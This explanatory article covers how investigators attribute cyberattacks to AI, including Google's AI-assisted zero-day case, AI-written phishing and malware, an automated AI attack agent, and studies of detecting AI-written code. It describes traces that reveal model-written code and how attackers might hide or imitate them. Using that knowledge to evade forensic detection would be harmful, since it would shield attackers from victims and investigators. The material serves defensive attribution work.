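# Attributing cyberattacks to AI and verifying claims of leaked AI models

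## What does it mean to say that an attack used AI?

Attributing a cyberattack means making a reasoned judgement about who or what tool was behind it, usually with a stated level of confidence. Investigators developed their methods for human attackers. Language models can now write working code, find flaws in software and operate a computer through its command line, so investigators also have to ask whether a model took part, which model it was, and how the attackers got access to it. An AI-assisted attack is one in which a model did at least one identifiable task, such as finding the flaw, writing the code or running the operation. This definition covers both an attack in which a model only tidied up one script and an attack that a model conducted from start to finish, so readers can't tell from the phrase "AI attack" how much the model did.

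### The basic terms

An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Malware is harmful software, such as a program that steals files or encrypts them for ransom. Attackers often use an exploit to get malware onto a machine, though an intruder with a stolen password may need neither. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know of before the software's maker has a fix. (NIST's *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, uses the narrower phrase "previously unknown" vulnerability, but a maker may know of a flaw for weeks before it has a fix.) Whether a flaw was a zero-day matters for claims about AI because someone or something had to discover it, while no one needs a model to find a flaw that is already public.

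A language model consists largely of its weights, the learned numbers that turn a prompt into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the maker's involvement. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights for download, and these models are called open-weight models. An AI agent is a model with access to tools such as a command line or a web browser. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next one, and it can continue for hours without human intervention.

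Provider logs are an AI company's records of accounts, prompts and outputs on its service. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its logs may contain prompts, responses and results from automated classifiers. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs. Under the strictest arrangement, described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. The same announcement previewed a system that looks for misuse across related requests and gives staff a limited signal about the type of activity, but not the text. An AI company asked about an attack may therefore have a full transcript, only a warning flag, or nothing.

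### One headline, six claims

In an invented case, intruders copy the customer records of Harrow Freight through a flaw in its file-transfer server that the server's maker has no fix for. Harrow's investigators recover a script with unusually neat explanatory comments, and the server's logs show 4,000 commands in 50 minutes. An anonymous forum post then boasts that the attack ran on an unreleased AI model whose weights have leaked, and that a foreign government paid for the attack. A newspaper runs the headline "Leaked AI hacks freight firm for foreign state". The headline rests on at least six separate claims, and Harrow's evidence so far is consistent with all of them being false.

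| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Other explanations for what Harrow has seen |
|---|---|---|
| A model wrote some of the code | The prompt and the answer that produced the script | A careful programmer; a script from a public website |
| A model found the flaw | A record, from before the break-in, of a model examining the server software and reporting the flaw | The attackers found it themselves or bought it |
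| A model ran the operation | A transcript in which a model reads each result and picks the next command, matching Harrow's records | An ordinary program working through a fixed list |
| It was this particular model | A session on the maker's service whose commands and times match Harrow's records | A false boast; a different model |
| The attackers reached it through an ordinary account, through resold or stolen access, or from leaked weights | Account, key and payment records; for leaked weights, the files themselves and signs of their use in this attack | No model at all, and so no route to one |
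| This person or state was behind it | Several independent links to a known group or its paymasters | A hoaxer; clues that point to someone else on purpose |

Some of the claims depend on others. An attacker can have used a model's leaked weights only if the attack involved that particular model, and therefore some model. The claim about the person or state is independent of these, and could be true of an attack that involved no AI. Proving one claim also does not necessarily prove the next. Investigators who found the exact prompt that produced the script would learn nothing about who discovered the flaw.

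It is easiest to go wrong when inferring how the attackers got access to the model. In an access leak, someone uses a model without authorisation while it still runs on its maker's or a partner's computers. In a weight leak, the weights themselves get out, and the maker can no longer see how the model is used. Suppose the maker of the model in the forum post searches its logs and finds nothing. A weight leak would explain this, but so would the attackers using another company's model or no model, the account belonging to a customer exempt from logging, or the logs having expired because Harrow noticed the theft seven weeks late. A matching session in the logs would be far more informative, because it would account for the attack without a weight leak, though it could not show that no copy exists elsewhere. Even then, the account holder might be another victim whose key the attackers had stolen.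 For open-weight models, there may be no company log to search, since anyone can run them on their own machines, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace.

That article summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment from February 2026. The report handled the same difficulty by giving "confirmed AI capabilities" and "potential AI involvement" separate columns in its table of attack trends. One source it quotes had observed AI-generated content inside a worm, a kind of malware that spreads by itself. Another said that an escalation "may reflect" attackers' growing use of AI, which is an inference from a trend that could have several causes. The report found it unclear whether AI had enabled substantial attacks beyond what the attackers could already do.

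Even "who did it" is more than one question. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguished between attributing an incident to a machine, to the human perpetrator and to the party ultimately responsible. Lin argued that all three involve some factual uncertainty, and that the third also raises legal, policy and political questions. Harrow might learn which server sent the commands but not who rented it, or identify the renter but be unable to show that a government gave the orders.

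### How analysts attribute an attack

Much current practice builds on *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), a US Department of Defense technical report. It divides an intrusion into events. In each event, an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. Capability means tools and techniques, and infrastructure means the addresses, domains, accounts and machines the adversary works through. These four features form the corners of a diamond, and analysts can follow the lines between them to investigate. For example, an analyst might go from malware on the victim's computer to the server it contacts, and from that server to other victims.

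Each corner has its own confidence value. An analyst can be nearly sure of the victim and the server while the adversary corner stays blank, and Caltagirone and colleagues expected it to be blank for most events, at least at the time of discovery. They also divided the adversary into the operator, who conducts the intrusion, and the customer, who stands to benefit from it. They separated infrastructure the adversary controls from infrastructure that belongs to an intermediary, who may be unwitting. Victims typically see the intermediary's machines, so the address in Harrow's records may well lead to a hijacked computer.

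The 2013 Diamond Model has no corner for AI. An AI model that writes a script fits under capability, and the company whose service runs it resembles the internet providers and domain registrars that Caltagirone and colleagues call service providers. An agent that runs the whole intrusion is harder to place because it does the operator's work, and the definition of an operator assumes a person. There is ordinarily still a human customer who set the agent going, and showing that an AI carried out the intrusion does not identify that customer.

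Analysts fill in the corners of the diamond by weighing many small clues. Indicators of compromise are among the most common. These are technical details, such as a server address or a file hash (a short code computed from a file's contents), that others can search for in their own systems. Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes how the security company Trend Micro grades evidence. Each type gets a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for its credibility, with A1 the best. A single internet address starts at D4, because attackers rent, share and discard addresses. A custom malware loader, a program that brings in other malware, starts at A2. Consistent targeting of one industry gets B2. Analysts then look for agreement across several corners and build the strongest rival explanation they can. If they cannot rule it out, they do not raise their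 confidence.

The process is deliberately slow, and a newspaper that names a culprit within a week has skipped nearly all of it. Unit 42, the threat-intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, starts with an "activity cluster", which normally requires at least two related events. It promotes the cluster to a temporary group when it is confident that a single actor is responsible, ideally after watching for six months or more. It names the group when it has high confidence and several pieces of evidence for every corner of the diamond.

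AI may also weaken the evidence that the method relies on most. Hilt grades custom malware highly because it takes effort to develop and often persists from one campaign to the next. Both reasons become weaker if a model can write a new loader for each victim in minutes. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) makes a related argument about attackers' habits, which analysts call tactics, techniques and procedures. Attribution by habit assumes that each adversary has a consistent and distinguishable toolkit, but groups that hand their work to AI agents may come to look alike. Analysts could find it harder to identify the attacker even as it becomes easier to tell that a model was involved.

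Attributing a cyberattack is hard even without the question of whether it used AI. In January 2022 attackers hit Ukrainian government systems with destructive malware, in an operation that investigators named WhisperGate. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) recounts how security companies agreed on the intelligence service responsible but not on the unit. CrowdStrike saw a resemblance to earlier malware from Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, and ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm "with varying degrees of confidence". Microsoft first gave the attackers a provisional label and in 2023 described them as a separate group within the same service. A US indictment in September 2024 charged members of another unit, 29155. Adamov and Carlsson also gave the attack's indicators and techniques to eight standard machine-learning classifiers. Five ranked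 Sandworm first, three of them with scores of around 90 per cent, and all five were wrong if the indictment is right.

### What "high confidence" means

Security companies take their terms for confidence largely from US intelligence. In Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, high confidence means consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps and assumptions and little potential for deception. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher rating. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary, dated or poorly corroborated, or that the reliability of its sources is questionable. Sophos adds that even a high-confidence judgement might be wrong.

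Confidence differs from probability. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, ties words of likelihood to percentages, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99. Confidence describes how good the basis for such an estimate is, and the directive forbids analysts to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Harrow's investigators might write that a model probably wrote the script, and then, in a separate sentence, that they have low confidence in this judgement because the script is their only evidence.

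"High confidence" may not mean the same thing when two different organisations use it, so a reader should look for the definition each one uses. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), written in 2019, criticised the directive for never defining the confidence levels. Agencies all put the quality of sources first, but only some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception.

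Confidence levels apply to separate claims and can change over time. In June 2025, *What's in an ASP?*, by Google threat analysts Roncone and Shields (2025), described a phishing campaign against critics of Russia. The analysts judged the attackers "likely" to be Russian state-sponsored and linked them with low confidence to APT29, a group that works for Russia's foreign intelligence service. SecurityBrief UK reported that by August 2026 Google had raised its confidence in a link to a sub-cluster of APT29 to moderate, and had high confidence that the attackers were connected to Russia. According to Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution*, the label "Suspected" covers both high and moderate confidence, which can hide such differences, while "Possible Association" means low confidence.

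### Base rates and likelihood ratios

There is a simple piece of arithmetic for how far a clue should move an opinion. The base rate is how common a thing is before any particular piece of evidence is on the table. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule that joins them is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

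where the prior odds come from the base rate and the posterior odds are the odds after the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents run one in ten break-ins like Harrow's, so that the prior odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that rapid bursts of commands occur in 60 per cent of the break-ins that agents run and in 15 per cent of the others, since ordinary scripts are fast too. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, and the posterior odds are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 per cent. The burst of commands has tripled the probability, and the claim is still more likely false than true. Evidence that is equally common either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. Analysts can multiply in further clues as long as the clues are independent. Two clues that the same hoaxer planted should count once.

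### Where the evidence sits

No single party holds all the evidence. The young field of AI forensics has the same problem. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a case in which a model's maker, who can inspect its training data, traces bad behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. An outside regulator can show that the behaviour is harmful but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused it. For an attack like Harrow's, there are five places to look for evidence.

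The attack code is usually the easiest evidence to share, and outsiders can examine it. Its style is weak evidence of whether a person or a model wrote it, because careful people and models can write similar code. The base-rate arithmetic above also applies to any detector of AI-written code.

The AI company may have records of the prompts, the answers and the account details, which could settle whether its model wrote the script and how the attackers accessed it. Outsiders can seldom check what the company says about these records, and its reputation is at stake.

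The attackers' machines might hold drafts, transcripts and tools together, and so connect several of the six claims. Investigators rarely get to see these machines, and the attackers could have altered what is on them.

Harrow's own logs record the times, commands and addresses. They are good evidence of what happened on the server, but they don't show much about whether a person, a script or a model chose each step.

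Last, somebody may produce a file of the supposedly leaked weights. Experts could compare it with the real model if the maker helped. A match would prove that the weights had leaked, but not that anyone had used them against Harrow.

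## What traces has AI left in attack code?

In the invented case of Harrow Freight, a script's unusually neat comments were the only hint that a model had written any code. In May 2026, Google announced a high-confidence judgement about a real attack, and its published evidence also came from a neatly commented script.

### The exploit Google found

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), released on 11 May, describes prominent cybercriminals who were planning a mass attack together. One of their tools was a Python script that exploited a zero-day flaw in a popular open-source program for administering computer systems through a web browser. The script let an intruder who had a valid username and password get past two-factor authentication, the login step that asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Google alerted the software's maker,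 which fixed the flaw.

Google wrote that it had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model "to support the discovery and weaponization" of the flaw. This was the first time Google had identified attackers with a zero-day exploit it believed they had developed with AI.

Google did not name the criminals, the software or the model, and it did not publish the full script. According to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, Google also did not say how it had discovered the exploit. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the analysis. It is also unclear how close the attack came to succeeding. Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals' errors had probably hindered them.

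There are also two versions of the key sentence. Volz (2026), in the New York Times' *Google Says Criminal Hackers Used A.I. to Find a Major Software Flaw*, quoted Google as having high confidence that the criminals "likely leveraged" a model. The report on Google's website does not include the word "likely". The US intelligence directive forbids combining "likely" with a confidence level, though it does not bind Google. Including the word means that Google had good grounds for thinking AI use was probable, rather than that it considered AI use close to settled.

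### The signs in the script

Google's published examples were explanatory notes, an invented severity score and textbook formatting.

The script contained many "educational" docstrings, which are notes inside Python code that explain what a function does. Models learn from huge numbers of tutorials and well-documented programs, and they usually write for a user who wants to understand the answer, so they tend to explain code without being asked. Criminals seldom have a reason to teach whoever reads their exploit. But some programmers comment heavily out of habit or training, and these criminals had partners who may have needed instructions.

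The severity score used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. The software's maker or a public database normally publishes a score once a flaw is known, but nobody had disclosed this one, so there was no official score to copy. Google described the score in the script as hallucinated, meaning a model had made it up. A model could easily do this, because write-ups of flaws usually include a score and models tend to reproduce familiar formats. A person has less reason to add a score, since it doesn't help the attack. But the scoring formula is public, and someone hoping to sell an exploit might calculate a score or invent one to impress buyers. Google did not explain how it ruled this out. The score is still probably the strongest of the published signs, because it is the hardest to explain by ordinary good coding habits.

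Formatting is much weaker evidence. Google cited a "textbook" Python style, detailed help menus and a clean block of code for colouring on-screen text. Models tend to write code in the most common way, and this style is common in teaching materials. But people can easily produce the same features. Free tools tidy layout automatically, Python's standard library can build a help menu from a list of options, and programmers copy colour-printing code between projects.

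These signs are also not independent, so analysts cannot simply multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose, with invented numbers, that teaching-style notes are four times as common in scripts by models as in scripts by people, and that detailed help menus are three times as common. Multiplying gives a ratio of 12. But people who write such notes often write detailed help menus too, so once an analyst has seen the notes, the menu adds little evidence. The true combined ratio might be nearer 5. CyberScoop reported that the signs were "inconsistent with human developers", which is too strong, because a person could have produced any of them, though less often than a model would.

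### Did a model also find the flaw?

The evidence above concerns who wrote the script, not who found the flaw. If a criminal had found the flaw by reading the software's code and then asked a chatbot to write the exploit, the script could have had the same notes, formatting and invented score.

Google also claimed that a model had helped to find the flaw, and its published reason was the type of flaw. The developer had written into the code an assumption about what to trust, which contradicted the program's own rule that users must pass two-factor authentication. Security researchers often search for flaws with fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of odd input until something breaks, or with static analysis tools, which scan the code for known dangerous patterns. Google argued that both are poorly suited to a logic mistake like this one, because the code runs normally and looks correct.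 The best language models can compare what a developer seems to have intended with what the code does, and Google wrote that they excel at finding such contradictions.

This argument makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, but it compares models only with automated tools. A person reading the code is a more obvious alternative, and people found logic mistakes that way long before language models existed. Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, a post on a security practitioner's blog, accepted that a model had found the flaw but described the task as one that had previously required a competent human auditor. It is therefore still possible that such an auditor found it. The type of flaw would be strong evidence that a model found it only if people rarely found such flaws, and Google gave no figures on that.

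Google's own position was less firm than its report suggests. CyberScoop reported that the team was fairly confident that the criminals had used AI "in a meaningful way" throughout, but had not yet determined whether AI had discovered the flaw. The two accounts are compatible if "support the discovery" includes lesser help, such as explaining unfamiliar code to a person who then spotted the mistake. Many readers probably didn't take it that way, and the New York Times headline said that the hackers had used AI to find the flaw, the part of the story with the least evidence.

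### Why not Gemini?

Google wrote that it did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, its own model, but gave no clear reason. It may have searched Gemini's logs for the script or for accounts linked to the criminals, but it did not mention doing so. The phrase "based on the structure and content of these exploits" comes between the remark about Gemini and the statement of high confidence, so it could apply to either. It more naturally applies to the statement of confidence, because the examples that follow are signs of AI in general and would not distinguish Gemini from other models.

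Press accounts were firmer. Quartz (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that a Google spokesperson had ruled out Gemini. CyberScoop wrote that Google was confident the model was neither Gemini nor Mythos, which Anthropic had announced the month before and shared with only a limited number of companies and government agencies. CyberScoop did not explain how Google could rule out Mythos without having its logs.

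Ruling out two models leaves many others, including the open-weight ones. Even for Gemini, a search of the logs might not be conclusive. In the same report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described services that pool accounts from several AI companies and send many customers' requests through a single connection, which can hide what any one customer is doing.

### Doubts about the case

In *Google says criminal hackers used AI to find a major software flaw*, a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter asked what could justify high confidence in that claim unless investigators had seized the attackers' computers and recovered their conversations with the model. Those conversations would be much stronger evidence than the code's style, since they could show whether the criminals already knew about the flaw or learned of it from the model.

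Others on Hacker News suspected that Google was promoting AI or seeking regulation that would suit it. Google sells both AI and security services, so the suspicion is reasonable. It is a reason to ask for more evidence, but it is weak evidence about whether Google's judgement was correct. A more interesting objection was that programmers everywhere now use AI, so nobody should be surprised that criminals do too. One commenter compared the headline to reporting that robbers had used a car. Because AI use is so common, Google's claim about the script is easier to believe but less important. The more important question is whether a model found the flaw.

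John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat-intelligence team, told the Times that other indicators supported the conclusion that AI had written the code, but he declined to discuss them. Companies often have good reasons to withhold such evidence, including protecting a source or keeping criminals from learning what gave them away. But outsiders can give little weight to evidence they cannot examine. As the Times reported it, Hultquist's remark was only about who wrote the code, not who found the flaw.

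The best outside support came from Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, who reviewed the findings before publication. Joyce told the Times that it can be hard to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a piece of code, but he found Google's clues compelling and called them "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene". The comparison slightly overstates the evidence, because the published signs fit many models rather than identifying one, and Google did not name a model.

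### Microsoft's phishing file

Microsoft (2025) published a list of such signs before Google did, in September 2025, when it described a phishing campaign, an attempt to trick people into handing over their passwords, that it had detected on 18 August and blocked. The attackers had taken over a small business's email account and mainly targeted organisations in the United States. Their emails carried an SVG file, an image format that can also contain working code, named to look like a PDF. To hide what the code did, the attackers disguised the file as a business dashboard and filled it with business vocabulary.

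The disguise was unusual enough for Microsoft's analysts to suspect AI. They gave the file to Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security work, and asked whether a model had written it. The answer was that this was highly likely, and it listed five signs. The table lists these signs with other possible explanations, which are not Microsoft's.

| Sign | Security Copilot's reasoning | What else could produce it |
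|---|---|---|
| Long descriptive names ending in random characters | Models often add random endings so that names do not clash | Programs that disguise code also generate random names |
| Many separate modules with repeated logic | Models over-engineer and generalise | A ready-made phishing kit that its developer built for reuse |
| Wordy, generic comments in formal business language | Typical of documentation by a model | The business disguise itself, whoever wrote it |
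| Thorough but formulaic disguising of the code | Matches the style of code by a model | Any automated disguising tool |
| Technically correct but unnecessary formatting | Models imitate examples in documentation | A person copying the same documentation, or drawing software that adds it automatically |

The comments are the clearest example of the problem. Formal business language would look out of place in most malware, but these attackers wanted the file to pass for a business document, so the comments would make sense even if a person had written every line. The likelihood ratio for this sign is therefore close to 1.

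The method was also weak. Microsoft's analysts already suspected AI when they asked Security Copilot about the code, and Microsoft did not report how often the tool mistakes a person's code for a model's. Security Copilot answered that the code was not something a person would typically write "from scratch", which does not rule out a person who used a kit. Microsoft itself said only that the campaign "likely" used AI-generated code.

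Doubt about whether AI had written the file made no difference to the victims, because Microsoft's filters blocked the emails for other reasons. The senders had addressed the emails to themselves and hidden the real recipients, the file name was misleading, and the link led to a web domain with a known connection to phishing.

### Leftovers from a conversation

Some later cases contain better evidence of AI use than tidy style. According to MalwareTips' *Emojis in PureRAT’s Code Point to AI-Generated Malware Campaign*, a forum post about research by the security teams Symantec and Carbon Black, attackers used fake job offers to distribute PureRAT, malware that gives them remote control of a computer. The researchers found emojis in the code's comments and suggested that models pick up the habit from social platforms such as Reddit. People use emojis too, so this is still only stylistic evidence.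 A stronger sign is that the code also contained a reminder to paste in another piece of code. Programmers do leave themselves reminders, but this one reads like a chatbot's instruction that the user copied along with the code.

Arctic Wolf, a security company, found a similar leftover in its own study of AI-assisted malware. The attackers had accidentally left references to web pages that a model had consulted in their code. A person would probably not type these by hand, so they can show that a model produced the text around them. They can't show that the attackers prompted the model, since the attackers might have copied the code from someone else. Arctic Wolf's other signs of AI use were tutorial-style comments, numbered steps, section headers like those in a chatbot's answers, and emojis.

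Arctic Wolf used its signs to write rules that search for more AI-assisted files. These rules are useful for finding malware, but the files they find can't be used to measure how common the signs are, because the rules selected files that had them. The source of a collection also matters. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way, and found that the great majority were demonstrations, security tests or submissions from researchers. Only 12 had turned up on the customer computers that its parent company's software monitors. A list of signs from such a collection may reflect how researchers write test code more than how criminals write code.

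Google's May report described another kind of trace in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two pieces of malware that attackers with links to Russia had used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless, useless code that seemed meant to hide the malicious part. In CANFAIL, comments explained that particular blocks of code were unused. Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred that the attackers had probably asked a model for filler, and that the model had labelled it. This is good evidence because someone adding decoy code by hand would have every reason not to label it. LONGSTREAM contained 32 separate checks for whether the computer was on daylight saving time. This is strange, but a simple program that generates filler could produce the same thing, so it is weaker evidence of a language model.

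Unmitigated Risk argued from the two cases that wordy comments and textbook structure, which used to give AI-written code away, now serve as camouflage, and that rules based on them will start to miss attacks. That is a fair warning for anyone trying to tell malware from legitimate software, since developers of legitimate software use models too. It matters less for the question of whether a model wrote the code, because the filler in CANFAIL is what led Google to infer that a model was involved. An attacker who imitated these signs on purpose would undermine that inference.

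By November 2026 Google was also describing traces left by what AI tools do during an attack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported on an AI system called exploit_agent. Google's team found that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave "noisy forensic traces" even when they succeed without human help. To study these traces, investigators would need the victim's records as well as the attack code.

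## How reliably can code be traced to an AI, or to one model?

Google cited teaching notes and textbook formatting as signs of AI involvement in the script it found in May 2026, but it gave no figure for how often such signs mislead. Researchers have measured how often automatic methods are wrong by testing them on code of known origin. The best methods are right more than nine times in ten when the test code resembles their training code, but they do far worse on unfamiliar kinds of program. None of these studies measured accuracy on malware.

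### How the methods work

Code stylometry measures coding style. Researchers first developed it to identify human programmers, and the same steps apply to models. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) applied them to C programs in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*.

They first collected samples of known origin. They wrote 300 templates for programming tasks, such as sorting a list of a given length, and filled in the blanks to make 4,000 tasks. They gave every task to eight models, threw out exact duplicates and programs that would not compile, and set aside a fifth for testing. The full collection holds 32,000 programs.

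They then trained classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Some classifiers use measurements such as file length, the number of comments and the shape of the syntax tree (a diagram of how the parts of a program nest inside one another). Other studies add layout, such as the use of tabs or spaces, and naming habits, such as userName or user_name. Other classifiers are neural networks already trained on large amounts of code, which process the program as text without a preset list of features. Both types give each candidate model a probability.

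Bisztray and colleagues' best neural network identified which of five models had written a piece of code 95.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A conventional classifier reached 90.8 per cent after less than a minute of training. Comments were the most useful clue, and removing them cut one network's accuracy from 92.7 to 85.5 per cent. In a separate test with two OpenAI models, no measurement of a program's structure changed the conventional classifiers' accuracy by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Google and Microsoft therefore had good reason to examine comments, although plenty of code has none.

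Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built the likelihood ratio into the method itself. They took a small language model and made two adjusted versions of it, one from files that models had written and one from files that people had written. Both versions read the suspect file one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and give each token a probability, based on what came before it. The score for a token is

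score = log p(token, AI version) − log p(token, human version)

A positive score means that the token is more typical of AI code, and the file's score is the average over all its tokens. The subtraction corrects for code that is predictable whoever writes it. For example, both versions give a high probability to a standard opening line, so that line scores close to zero. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human files, the full method caught 47 per cent of the files that involved AI. Xu and colleagues caught only 19 per cent when they compared the AI version with the original, unadjusted model instead.

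None of these methods needs help from the model's maker, unlike marks that a company deliberately builds into its model's output.

### Did a person or an AI write it?

The most encouraging result is a low rate of false positives, meaning human code wrongly flagged as AI. Xu and colleagues ran their detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when AI assistants were not yet in wide use. It flagged 0.55 to 0.81 per cent of them, depending on the version.

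The trade-off was that even the best version caught only 48 per cent of the files in which a model had written or substantially changed any part. It did well when a model had written the whole file, even a model that was new to it, and worst when a model had filled gaps in a person's file. On an outside collection of files that people and AI had written together, it caught at most 19 per cent.

In the programming language where the detector did worst, its false-positive rate was about ten times the overall rate. The low overall rate also applies only to verdicts on whole files. When the detector marked individual lines as AI-written, it wrongly marked 17 per cent of the lines in the old human files. Some highlighted lines are therefore to be expected in files that no AI has touched, though a printout of them would look like strong evidence.

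Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, *AICD Bench*, and got much worse results. Their collection has about two million code samples and covers 77 models and nine programming languages. They trained detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on a mixture that included other languages, research code and ordinary software. They scored the detectors with macro F1, which rates performance on each category, counting both missed cases and false alarms, and then averages the ratings. Random guessing scored about 46 out of 100, and every detector they trained scored lower.

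The detectors' scores fell more when the type of program was new than when the language was new. Averaged over the detectors, the score was 63 when both were familiar, 42 when only the language was new, and 20 when only the type of program was new. Some human samples were misclassified by every detector, but no AI sample was. Orel and colleagues found nothing in these human samples that resembled a model's style. The samples were just unlike the human code in the training set. Human-written attack code could be mislabelled as AI-written because it is also unlike the human code in most training sets.

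Macro F1 is useful because plain accuracy can be badly misleading. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) describes an entry in a competition on detecting AI-written code. In one part, entrants had to identify whether a person or one of ten model families had written each sample. People had written 88.4 per cent of the samples. A standard classifier reached 88.4 per cent accuracy, but its macro F1 was only 0.086 out of 1 because it almost never identified a model. In another part, entrants only had to distinguish human code from machine code. Chauhan and Nur's system scored 0.993 on code like its training data and 0.845 on new languages and types of program. That is a much smaller fall than Orel and colleagues found, so careful training can help.

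Existing tools can fail in the opposite way, by labelling human code as AI. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested two published detectors on 18 human and 126 AI solutions to programming problems. Both detectors labelled almost everything as AI, and neither recognised a single human solution. Djire concluded that detectors become outdated as new models appear. That is plausible in general, but it doesn't fit this result well, because the mistakes were on human code, which new models do not change, and most of the AI tools tested were several years old. With only 18 human samples, the test shows that these detectors can fail badly but not how often they do.

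Djire also asked eight general-purpose models whether a person or an AI had written each sample, much as Microsoft's analysts asked Security Copilot about their phishing file. GPT-5-mini was 76 to 96 per cent accurate, depending on which tool had written the code. Llama answered "AI" almost every time, and Gemini 2.5 tended to answer "human". GPT-5-mini became considerably less accurate when asked to consider particular features first. A chatbot's opinion is therefore weak evidence unless someone has tested that chatbot, with that exact question, on similar code.

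Models are also poor at recognising their own code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models solutions to programming problems, one at a time, and asked whether they had written each one. After correcting for how readily each model said yes, accuracy was between 49 and 58 per cent, where chance is 50. When the models had to choose between two solutions, most tended to claim the longer one. Claude Haiku 4.5, choosing between its own code and GPT-5's, was right only 31.5 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on the same code could tell most of the models apart, so the code contained a signal that the models were not using.

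### Which model wrote it?

Investigators may also want to know which model wrote the code. The best results come from studies that gave every model the same tasks. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 server programs from 20 models. Their classifier told five OpenAI models apart with 95.8 per cent accuracy. For all 20 models, they reported 88.5 per cent in their summary and about 86 per cent in their detailed results. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 91,804 solutions to programming puzzles, written by four models in four languages. Their method compares different models' answers to the same task to estimate which part of a program the task dictates, then subtracts that part, which should leave the model's style. According to Barkhordar and Thapa, the method scores about 93 per cent even on code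 without comments.

*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) used security-related tasks, such as storing passwords, which are somewhat closer to an investigator's material. Rashidi collected 411 samples from nine open-weight models and 117 written by people on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. A classifier separated people from models with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 78 per cent for always answering "model". But the best clues were the length of the sample and whether it contained functions and imports. Forum answers are often fragments, while Rashidi asked the models for complete programs, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise forum answers. It identified the right model out of seven only 48 per cent of the time.

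| Study | Code | Choices | Result | Simple guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisztray and colleagues | C programs for set tasks | 5 models | 95.4% correct | 20% |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | JavaScript server programs | 20 models | 86 to 88.5% correct | 5% |
| Rashidi | Security-related tasks | 7 open-weight models | 48% correct | 17% |
| Orel and colleagues | Varied code in nine languages | 11 model families or a person | Macro F1 of 33 out of 100 | About 6 |

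Orel and colleagues' result is probably the best guide to an investigation, because their code came from many sources and the detectors had to handle many models. Their best detector correctly identified OpenAI's code 81 per cent of the time, but that family contained only two models. It correctly identified DeepSeek's code 7 per cent of the time, and attributed 13 per cent of DeepSeek's samples to OpenAI and 15 per cent to people. Bisztray and colleagues also found DeepSeek the hardest model to identify, though their classifier got 723 of 800 DeepSeek samples right.

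All of these classifiers choose from a fixed list. If the real author is not on it, the classifier will name another model, possibly with a high probability. The models that Bisztray and colleagues tested were current in early 2025, and an attacker today would probably use something newer. It is difficult to identify a new version's family from its resemblance to older models. Across Orel and colleagues' detectors, the average score for naming the family was 15 out of 100 for models they had trained on and 5 for new ones. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) reports a more promising result for ordinary prose rather than code, with a method that chose the right family 74 per cent of the time when both the subject matter and the model version were new.

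In the invented Harrow Freight case, the forum post blamed an unreleased model. Outsiders would have no samples of that model's code to train a classifier on, so they could not use one to confirm the claim. If a classifier matched the code to a public model, that would not refute the claim either.

### Short, mixed and compiled code

Investigators rarely get a complete, unmodified program. They may have only a few lines, which contain little evidence of style. In the outside collection that Xu and colleagues used, the typical AI-written passage was two lines long, and every method they tried was close to chance at identifying the AI's lines.

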